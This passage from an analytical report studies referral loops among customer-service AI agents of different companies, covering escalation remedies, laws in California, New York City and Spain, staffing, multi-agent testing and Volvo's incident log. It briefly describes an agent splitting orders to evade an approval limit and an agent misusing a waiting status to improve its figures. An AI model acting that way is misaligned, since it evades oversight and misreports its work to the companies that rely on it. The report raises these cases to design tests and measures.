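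Loop detectors can make this worse if they reset the referral count whenever a person handles the case, or treat that person's involvement as a new fact, because the agents will then allow another full round of referrals. A referral by an employee should count like any other, and only a decision or new evidence should count as a change.

Both companies also have to escalate the same case. If each escalated 2% of their shared cases independently, both would have a person on the same case only 4 times in 10,000. The real number would be higher, because a case that is hard for one company is often hard for the other. The companies can avoid relying on chance by agreeing that when one assigns a person and tells the other, the other must assign one too.

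### Named contacts, a joint desk or an ombudsman

| Remedy | What it can decide | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named contact at each company | Whatever the two contacts agree on | Two employees per case, and a current list of contacts | The contacts disagree |
| A joint desk | Anything within limits that the companies set beforehand | Shared staff, with access to both companies' records | Large claims, and companies outside the scheme |
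| An ombudsman | Complaints within its legal remit | Case fees and a long wait | Urgent cases, and companies outside its remit |

Named contacts are the easiest escalation route to arrange. Each contact should be a role that somebody always fills, because an individual employee will go on holiday or change jobs. Arranging contacts for every pair of companies becomes unwieldy in a large network, since 12 companies form 66 pairs. Two contacts can also get stuck in a disagreement, just as two agents can, so they need a tie-breaking rule, such as a fixed order of ownership.

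A joint desk can decide a case without getting both companies to agree on it. The retailer and the carrier could let the desk charge either of them up to £200 per parcel and order a search of the depot. The desk would then have the money and records that a neutral coordinator usually lacks. But each company would have to let outsiders spend its money and see its customers' data, and each might suspect the desk of favoring the other. A desk probably makes sense only for companies that share many cases.

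An ombudsman, an independent official or body that decides complaints, can rule against a company that objects, but its remit often covers only one industry. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can bind a payment provider if the customer accepts its decision, but it can't order a carrier to search a depot. A buyer with a complaint against three companies may need several ombudsmen, and each could decide that the complaint belongs to another. The loop ends only if one ombudsman's remit covers all the companies or the ombudsmen forward complaints to each other. Ombudsmen also tend to be slow, partly because they usually give the company a chance to answer first. The delay may be tolerable for a disputed refund but not for missing medication.

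No published study seems to compare these remedies for cases between AI agents. It would be reasonable to begin with named contacts, add a joint desk where two companies share hundreds of stuck cases, and keep the ombudsman for disputes that neither can settle.

### California's fifteen minutes

California's AB 1609 takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), such a business must give customers a simple way to ask for a person, during its regular hours, on every platform where it provides customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

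- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes
- set a specific time, within one business day, when a person will call or otherwise connect

After the connection, the business must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests made by e-mail, web form or voicemail. The business also must not present a chatbot as human.

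Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and customers have no right to sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. An early draft would have required a complaints process for customers who couldn't get help from a person, but the final text doesn't include that requirement.

The law applies to each company separately. The person must provide customer service but needn't have the power to decide anything, so a company could comply by connecting the buyer to an employee who refers them to the carrier.

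It is also unclear whether the buyer counts as the carrier's customer. AB 1609 covers only services that the customer pays for, and the retailer paid the carrier. But a prosecutor could argue that the buyer paid for delivery through the retailer. A payment service that is free to buyers may fall outside the law too.

AB 1609 doesn't help the retailer's employee who is stuck with the carrier's agent, because it defines a customer as a natural person and exempts channels reserved for communication between businesses. It also exempts consumer reporting agencies, which hold the kind of false debt record that a refund can't fix, although federal law has separate rules for disputing such records.

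### New York City's proposal

On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules for automated customer service. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rules would apply to any company doing business in the city and to any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, that includes phone menus as well as chatbots, and companies would have to tell consumers at the start that they aren't dealing with a person.

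Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, describes a duty to connect people quickly to a human if a chatbot can't fulfill their request. New York City's draft rules seem more flexible. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, the city would presume that a company breaks the rules if it offers no route to a person, but the company could rebut that presumption. The standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the company can offer one of seven alternatives, such as a callback within a stated time.

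Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) explains that the department can also issue subpoenas and sue for restitution and court orders. The rules were still a proposal on November 17, two days before their public hearing. If the city adopts them, companies will get a transition period.

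One provision comes close to banning loops. A company would commit a deceptive practice if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that don't address their problem, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers. This might apply to a retailer's agent that sends the same buyer to the carrier four times. But each referral may be relevant and correct on its own, so the city would probably have to show that the repetition was unreasonable. Blaming any one company would be even harder if three companies had each referred the buyer once.

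### Spain's deadline for an answer

Spain's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) limits how long customers wait for a person and how long companies can take to resolve a complaint. Customers can demand a person (KPMG, 2026). The law covers large companies, such as those with more than 250 employees, and providers of basic services, including post, transport and finance (Tirant, 2025). It applies to companies established in Spain or in another country (KPMG, 2026). Companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt, according to *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026).

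A bot must let the customer switch to a person at any time, including at the start, according to a briefing by Monlex (2026). The briefing also mentions a standard of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente en la normativa de protección* (2026) explains that a call counts as answered when the customer can state the reason for it and ask for personal attention. On that reading, a call could meet the three-minute standard before a person is on the line.

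Companies must resolve complaints within 15 working days, or within five for wrongful charges, according to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*. Kiwa, which offers audits, adds that accredited outside firms must audit the companies every year.

The law applies even if a third party runs the customer service, as Confianza Online's *Guía sobre la Ley de Servicios a la Clientela* notes, so a retailer can't escape it by outsourcing its chatbot. Management Solutions (2026) describes a customer as a consumer who has bought a good, received a personalized offer or signed a contract with a service company. An independent carrier is therefore a harder case, because the parcel's buyer is clearly the retailer's customer but may have no contract with the carrier.

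The payment provider may follow different rules, because sector regulations take precedence, especially in finance. Palá Laguna (2026) describes a separate complaints procedure for financial firms in *Los servicios de atención al cliente de las entidades financieras*. So the retailer could have to resolve the buyer's complaint within 15 working days while the carrier and the payment provider follow other rules or owe the buyer no answer.

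### Federal and EU measures

The United States seems to have no general federal right to reach a person. In 2025, two senators proposed a bill that would require call-center agents to disclose their location and whether they are AI, and to transfer customers to a US-based call center on request. In June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far.

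EU law covers part of the problem. Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, including marketplaces, to offer users a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. Ordinary shops that sell their own goods aren't intermediaries, and neither are parcel carriers. Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers who buy financial services online a right to human intervention before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards. Neither measure requires two companies to settle a case together.

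### Objections and replies

Businesses objected most to the time limits. The first version of AB 1609 with a deadline gave companies five minutes, and Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the bill's requirements too rigid. Lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour, according to GovTech. Legislators settled on 15 minutes or a scheduled call. They also excused failures caused by emergencies and other circumstances beyond a company's control.

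A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) warned that artificial time limits would rush employees, cause mistakes and compromise data security. The final law limits waiting time, not the length of a conversation, which answers part of this objection. But a company with a long queue and too few employees will still press them to finish quickly. The coalition also objected to a new duty to offer telephone service, but the final law doesn't require companies to add a channel they weren't already offering on January 1, 2027.

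InternetWorks, an industry group, complained that the bill treated free apps, paid subscriptions and business tools alike. The final text exempts services with a free option and lines reserved for businesses. Its good-faith standard is also lenient, since a company can meet it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. With these concessions, the remaining burden looks modest for companies of this size.

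In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) presents the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a set of New York City Council bills that are separate from the department's rules. The Chamber fears that broad definitions of "chatbot" and similar terms will cover routine customer-service tools that pose little risk. This is a fair concern for laws aimed at the most powerful AI systems, but it has less force against a rule on customer service, because a phone menu from 2005 can leave a caller stuck just as a new chatbot can.

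A more basic objection is that capable agents will make human staff unnecessary. The Senate committee quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who argued in 2025 that AI could already do "everything that any customer support agent at that company could do". Even if he is right, this doesn't solve the parcel case. The retailer's agent has no authority over the carrier, and the retailer can't give it any, however capable it is. This is also a weakness of the laws, since a human employee of the retailer has no authority over the carrier either.

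Both sides have interests at stake. The Communications Workers of America, the union that sponsored AB 1609, has members whose jobs depend partly on companies employing people to answer customers.

### Staffing the promise

Suppose a company handles 10,000 cases a day, escalates 2% of them, and spends 20 minutes on each. The work is

200 × 20 minutes ≈ 67 hours,

or 12 people at six productive hours a day. If two companies each assign a person to every escalated case, they need 24 people between them. A joint desk could be cheaper. If one person at the desk needs 25 minutes because there are two sets of records to read, the work is about 83 hours, which takes 14 people.

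Twelve people can handle 216 cases a day, but even with only 200 cases, some will have to wait because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than 20 minutes. The Erlang C formula, which call centers use to plan staffing, estimates these waits. The figures assume that cases arrive at random during the six hours when everyone is working.

| Employees | Average wait | Customers who wait more than 15 minutes | Highest escalation rate they can keep up with |
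|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 minutes | 37% | 2.16% |
| 13 | 5 minutes | 12% | 2.34% |
| 14 | 2 minutes | 4% | 2.52% |

Two more employees therefore cut the share of long waits from over a third to one in 25. A company with only 12 employees could comply with the California law by scheduling calls for the busiest periods, but it would have little spare capacity for a bad week.

If the escalation rate rises to 3%, perhaps because the carrier has changed its rules, 300 cases arrive each day and 84 of them remain unfinished. By the end of the third day, the queue holds 252 cases, more than a day's work, and the company can no longer promise a decision within one business day. After ten days it holds 840 cases, or almost four days' work. Customers who hear nothing contact the company again, and if it counts each contact as a new case, the queue grows faster.

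When the queue exceeds a day's work, the company can still meet the ownership guarantee on paper. Every case has an owner and a dated next action, but the owner keeps moving the date. A better guarantee would specify what happens when there is such a backlog. For example, if a third of the 300 daily cases are small claims, the company could refund them without review until the queue shrinks. It would pay some false claims, but only 200 cases a day would need a person's decision, and 12 people can manage that many.

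## Testing the network and measuring it in use

A company can't plan its staffing without knowing how many cases will get stuck, and it can't find that out by testing its own agent alone. The companies need to test their agents together before launch and track whole cases, rather than single contacts, after it.

### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Each company in the parcel loop may have tested its agent carefully and found that it follows the company's rules. The loop doesn't appear in any of the results because no test follows a buyer from one company to the next.

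Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, came out a year before their study for the Australian government. It describes six ways groups of agents can fail, several of which could cause or hide a loop.

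Agents can use the same word differently. In one of the report's invented examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation. Two parcel agents could likewise mean different things by "resolved".

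Agents can also obstruct each other while each pursues its own target. For example, one agent tries to keep products in stock while another tries to avoid tying up cash in inventory. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. If three companies' agents all misread the same delivery record, their agreement looks like confirmation that the misreading is correct.

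Reid and colleagues cover only systems in which one organization controls every agent, and they expect coordination problems to multiply when different organizations control the agents. Their warning therefore applies even more strongly to the parcel case. Their methods are harder to apply there, because many of them require testers to configure every agent and read its messages and memory.

### Tests before launch

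The companies can avoid part of this problem by each supplying a test copy of its agent, connected to invented orders and payments. Each company can keep its agent's instructions private, since the other agents only need to exchange messages with it. But the copy must match the live agent. As Reid and colleagues point out, rewording a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent, so the companies should record the version of every agent in each test.

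| Test | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Case on a boundary | The buyer writes 47 hours after the delivery scan, when the rule asks for 48, and again after 49 | The case has one clear owner both times |
| Case that no rule covers | The carrier put the parcel in a locker that has since disappeared | One company keeps the case and escalates it |
| Justified return | The buyer comes back with the carrier's written confirmation of the loss | The retailer accepts the case |
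| Pointless return | The buyer comes back with nothing new | The referrals stop and a person gets the case |
| Agent offline | The carrier's agent doesn't answer an offer | The retailer keeps the case when the time limit passes |
| Member gone | The payment provider has left the network | The other agents no longer refer cases to it |
| Changed policy | The carrier stops taking claims from recipients, but the retailer's directory lists the old rule | The carrier refuses with a reason, and the retailer keeps the case |
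| False claim | The buyer received the parcel | The buyer gets a refusal and can appeal |

A run should pass only if the case ends with a final answer, or with an owner who has a dated next step. Correct replies aren't enough, because every reply in the parcel loop is correct. The test includes the false claim because a network in which every agent pays every claim would never loop.

The referral map is a good source of boundary cases, because each condition in an acceptance rule suggests a case that just meets it and one that just fails it. Cases that no rule covers are harder to find, since nobody has written them down. Old complaints can help testers find them, as can cases that employees of two companies decide differently.

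If each of three agents can be working normally, offline, gone or running a new policy, there are 4³ = 64 combinations to test. Testing one fault at a time takes only ten settings, one with no faults and nine with a single fault, but it misses loops that occur only when two faults coincide. For example, the carrier may be offline, so the retailer sends cases meant for the carrier to the payment provider, which has just begun sending such cases to the retailer. The companies could also test the pairs of faults that seem most likely.

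Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulations to a realistic but isolated test environment, then to a small pilot with real cases, and finally to full use with monitoring. They warn that a pilot often has more human supervision than the finished system, which can hide coordination problems. If employees quietly rescue stuck parcels during the pilot, the network will look better than it is, so the companies should count every rescue as a failure.

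### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose 300 test cases produce no loops. If the true loop rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099.

A test of about 300 runs without a loop supports a claim that the loop rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, so a claim that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 runs without a loop. A company with 10,000 cases a day could pass the smaller test and still have nearly 100 loops daily.

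A test that finds a loop can still support a claim if it is large enough:

| Loops found | Runs needed to claim less than 1% | Runs needed to claim less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The companies have to choose the number of runs beforehand. If they stop as soon as the result looks good, the bound no longer holds. It also fails if they repair an agent after a loop and still count the earlier successes, because those runs tested a different version of the agent.

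Repeated runs of the same case may not be independent tests. If the companies run 30 cases ten times each and the agents make the same decisions every time, the companies have 30 independent results rather than 300, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Repetition does help to show how often an agent decides the same case differently.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of case in the test, in the same proportions. If 15 of the 300 cases lie on a boundary between two companies' rules, the test is consistent with a loop rate of up to 18% among such cases. If no parcel in the test is lost while the carrier's agent is offline, the test provides no information about that kind of case. The mix of cases from customers may also differ from the mix in the test. For example, a network tested mostly in spring could receive far more cases about late parcels in December.

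Testers can study rare failures more efficiently by inducing them than by waiting for them to occur in ordinary cases. If the carrier's agent is offline 0.1% of the time, testers would need about 300,000 ordinary runs to get 300 in which it is offline, but they could get the same number by switching it off for 300 runs. Reid and colleagues favor inducing failures for this reason.

They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in real use, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. If the simulation has no failures, the product is zero whatever the factor, so the companies should multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead. A factor of five would turn an upper bound of 1% into 5%. Choosing the factor requires judgment, but stating one is better than assuming that simulated buyers behave exactly like real ones.

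### Four measures for a network in use

After launch, the companies can follow four numbers:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Referrals per case | All referrals divided by all cases, including cases that nobody resolved |
| Return share | Cases that return to an earlier holder with nothing new, divided by all cases |
| Time without an owner | The time, from first contact to final answer, in which no organization has a duty to move the case forward |
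| Share resolved | Cases with a final answer within a set period, such as 30 days, divided by all cases |

These figures should group cases by the date they opened, because a report on cases closed in May leaves out every case that agents are still passing to each other.

A progress check can give the return share if the agents record the facts behind each decision. Otherwise, a person or a language model has to read the messages. Reid and colleagues advise comparing a model's judgments with those of human readers, and repeating the comparison whenever the agents or the judging model changes.

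Suppose 1,000 buyers have parcel problems in a month. The three companies each resolve 320 cases at first contact, 960 in total. The other 40 cases go around the circle twice, through six referrals, before the buyers give up. Every agent logs every contact as handled.

The 40 buyers account for 240 contacts, so the companies log 1,200 contacts in total and report that their agents handled 100% of them. As with the containment rate, the figure would still be 100% if 400 buyers had been stuck in the loop.

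The four measures give a different picture:

- Referrals per case are 240 / 1,000 = 0.24.
- The return share is 40 / 1,000 = 4%.
- If nobody owns the 40 cases during a follow-up period of 30 days, they spend 1,200 days without an owner.
- The share resolved is 96%.

The average number of referrals looks harmless and the typical buyer has none, so the companies should also report how many cases exceed a limit, such as three referrals or two days without an owner. The 4% of cases caught in the loop cause 20% of the contacts.

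The companies can then set an alarm on the share of cases that return. If that share is normally 1% and 1,000 cases arrive each day, about 10 return on an average day. By chance alone, 20 or more would return on roughly one day in 300, so a count that high is a good reason to check whether a company has just changed its rules.

### Volvo's incident log

The best public record of how people pass cases to each other may be a log from Volvo IT Belgium. It records 65,533 events across 7,554 incidents, such as faults that users reported to the help desk. Volvo supplied the log for a contest in 2013 and asked, among other things, how often cases "ping-pong" between support teams. *Business Process Intelligence Challenge 2013*, by van Dongen, Weber and colleagues, summarizes the 12 entries. The entrants disagreed about what to count, although they all had the same data.

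One entry, by vanden Broucke and two colleagues, counted the incidents that changed teams, then searched for those that returned to an earlier team. Bautista, Akbar and colleagues, in *Process Mining in Information Technology Incident Management*, counted returns as a share of transfers. Dudok and van den Brand, in *BPIC'13*, required at least four transfers, reasoning that two may be normal when a specialist has to help. Arias and Rojas, in *BPIC 2013*, kept only cases that lasted more than 33 days and looked for pairs of teams that sent work to each other.

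| Analysis | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| vanden Broucke | Incidents with any change of team | 3,820 (51%) |
| vanden Broucke | Incidents that returned to an earlier team | 1,258 (17%) |
| Bautista and colleagues | Transfers that returned to an earlier team | 3,173 of 16,384 (19%) |
| Dudok and van den Brand | Incidents with four or more transfers | 670 (9%) |
| Arias and Rojas | Ping-pong relationships between teams in long cases | 12 or 5, depending on the threshold |

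Volvo's problem could look serious or minor depending on whether someone cited 51% or 9%. The second row comes closest to measuring deflection loops, but it includes justified returns, and Bautista and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell the two apart using the log.

The 9% figure leaves out incidents that went to one other team and straight back, because that takes only two transfers. It may also include some that never returned to a team that had already handled them. Dudok and van den Brand classed 354 of their 670 incidents as "circular" because four or more teams had taken part. But an incident can be transferred four times among five teams without returning to any of them. The other 316 incidents involved only two or three teams, so each must have returned to a team at least once. In the worst example, an incident was transferred 20 times, 16 of them between the same two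 teams, and took over a year to resolve.

In the winning entry, *Process Mining-based Understanding and Analysis of Volvo IT's Incident and Problem Management*, Kang, Kang and colleagues counted every change of team but ignored incidents still waiting in a new team's queue, because that team hadn't accepted them yet. This rule gives a fair count of handoffs, but an incident that a team sends back without accepting appears never to have left the previous team. Those transfers matter most for deflection loops, so a network should record offers and acceptances separately.

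The definition also affects which teams get blamed. In *BPI Challenge 2013*, Van den Spiegel, Dieltjens and Blevi focused on the teams with the most status changes, above all G97 and G96. But a busy team passes on many incidents simply because it receives many. Bautista and colleagues counted only 4% of G96's 1,686 transfers as returns, compared with 62% of the 546 transfers by a smaller team, D4. They also found that 5% of the teams accounted for 73% of the returns, so repairing a few relationships might remove most returns. Paszkiewicz and Picard, in *Analysis of the Volvo IT Incident and Problem Handling Processes*, nevertheless summed up the same log as showing "little localized ping-pong behavior".

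Incidents that returned to an earlier team took an average of 465.6 hours, versus 201.0 hours for those that didn't. Bautista and colleagues compared only products that had incidents of both kinds, so differences between products don't explain the gap. But difficult incidents may be slower and also more likely to return, in which case preventing the returns would save less time than the full gap.

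### Clocks that stop and cases that are missing

Volvo measured its teams by resolution time, but the clock stopped whenever an employee set an incident to "Wait - User". Volvo suspected that some employees used this status to improve their figures. According to Van den Spiegel and colleagues, incidents spent more than 34% of the total time in this status. Much of that may have been genuine waiting, since the log doesn't record whether anybody had asked the user a question. An agent could also learn to misuse a waiting status if its company rewarded short resolution times. The measure of time without an owner should therefore count calendar time, and an agent that says it is waiting for the buyer should have to point to the question it sent.

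Even "resolved" can be defined in different ways. Paszkiewicz and Picard found eight incidents still running, whereas Kang and colleagues reported 1,980 as uncompleted. The larger number apparently includes every incident whose last status wasn't "closed", even if an employee had solved it during the first call. Companies need to agree on what counts as resolved before they compare the share of cases they resolve.

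The log also contains almost no unresolved cases. Van den Spiegel and colleagues noticed that nearly all the incidents had closed in May 2012 and that earlier months were almost empty, and concluded that the sample might not represent normal resolution times. An incident that had circulated for a year and was still open would probably be missing, so the figures for returns cover almost only cases that were eventually resolved.

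### Learning routes from past reassignments

A log can also help identify better routes. *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs* (Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann, 2009) studied 445,000 bug reports from two open-source projects, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser developer Mozilla. Among the roughly 64,000 bugs that developers had both assigned and verified, 44% of Eclipse's and 37% of Mozilla's had been "tossed", or reassigned to another developer, about 25,000 in total.

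The researchers turned this history into a Markov model, in which the probability of the next move depends only on who has the bug now. They skipped the intermediate steps, so if a bug went from A to B to C and D fixed it, the model recorded A to D, B to D and C to D. For parcels, suppose the retailer's agent passed on 30 cases, and the payment provider eventually resolved 20 of them and the carrier 10. The model would rank the payment provider as the first to try, with a probability of 67% against 33% for the carrier, even if the retailer's agent had sent all 30 cases to the carrier first.

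Jeong and colleagues built the model from older bugs and tested it on later ones, always trying the most probable developer first. For Mozilla bugs that had originally taken nine steps, the predicted path averaged 2.5. The study's claim of up to 72% fewer reassignments comes from this group. Such long paths are rare, as only 45 of the 49,431 verified Mozilla bugs had ten or more assigned developers. For short paths, the model removed few steps and sometimes added one. Between 30% and 40% of the searches failed because the graph didn't connect the starting developer to the one who fixed the bug. Jeong and colleagues only predicted paths for old bugs and didn't reroute any live ones.

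The model also helped when the researchers combined it with software that chose developers from the text of a report. For each developer on the software's list, they added the person that developer most often tossed bugs to. In one Mozilla test, the chance that the first two names included the right one rose from 33% to 56%. The first name never changed, so this version would not help an agent that refers each case to a single company.

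The method has a more basic limit for unowned cases, because every path in the model ends with somebody who fixed the bug. If no company ever accepts a certain kind of parcel case, the model has no successful path to learn from, and a better router would only send the case to the wrong companies faster.

### Routing with a language model

A language model can choose a destination by reading the case and a description of each organization, even if the network has no history. It probably understands an unusual complaint better than the text classifiers of 2009, which worked from the words in a report. Two recent systems offer some evidence about such choices. The Publio–BeaBot trial used only nine test cases, so even if its language model had routed all of them correctly, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would have been 28%.

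The best model in EntCollabBench completed 62% of its tasks. A task could fail for many reasons besides a wrong choice of colleague, so this figure isn't the model's routing accuracy. A test should therefore follow the case after the router chooses an agent, because a good choice is of little use if that agent lacks the details to handle the case.

When companies test a router on old tickets, it is better to count how often it picks the organization that finally resolved the case than how often it picks the destination their employees chose. Scoring it against employees' choices rewards it for copying their mistakes. If employees always sent missing-parcel cases to the carrier, a router that did the same would score 100% on those cases, even if other organizations resolved some of them.

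The test also needs tickets that nobody owns, which the router should not send to anyone. Suppose 500 of 10,000 tickets have no owner, and a router sends all 500 somewhere anyway but chooses correctly for 90% of the rest. Its measured accuracy is 90% if the testers leave out the 500 and 85.5% if they include them. Those 500 wrong choices are also the most likely to start a loop.

### When every company has its own log

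Volvo's analysts could trace an incident through several hundred teams because the incident kept the same number throughout and every team used the same list of statuses. The Finnish chatbots shared enough data to put an upper limit on their loops. A retailer, a carrier and a payment provider share less data to begin with. Without a shared case identifier, each has a list of short contacts that seem unrelated.

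The organizations' separate figures can also mislead when combined. In the example of 1,000 cases, the retailer deals with 360 different buyers and 40 of them come back, so it calculates a return share of 11%. The carrier and the payment provider also calculate 11%. The true share for the network is 4%, because all three counted the same 40 buyers. Adding up their returning buyers gives 120, three times the real number.

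With a shared identifier, each company could send an independent body only the identifier, the time, and whether it accepted, refused or resolved the case, instead of its full records. The body could then count referrals and calculate the time without an owner and the share resolved. For the return share, the companies would also need to send a code that changes whenever a fact relevant to their decision does. The body could publish figures for each pair of companies, showing where cases go back and forth without revealing what the buyers wrote.

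A company whose partners refuse to take part can still survey its customers. Two weeks after a referral, the retailer could contact a random sample of the buyers it referred elsewhere and ask whether anyone had solved their problem. If 8 of 200 said no, the share of all referred buyers with unsolved problems would probably be between 2% and 8%. Buyers who have given up may be less likely to answer, so the retailer should call some of those who don't reply to its first message. The survey can reach buyers whose cases are marked closed in every log, but it can't identify which company failed them.
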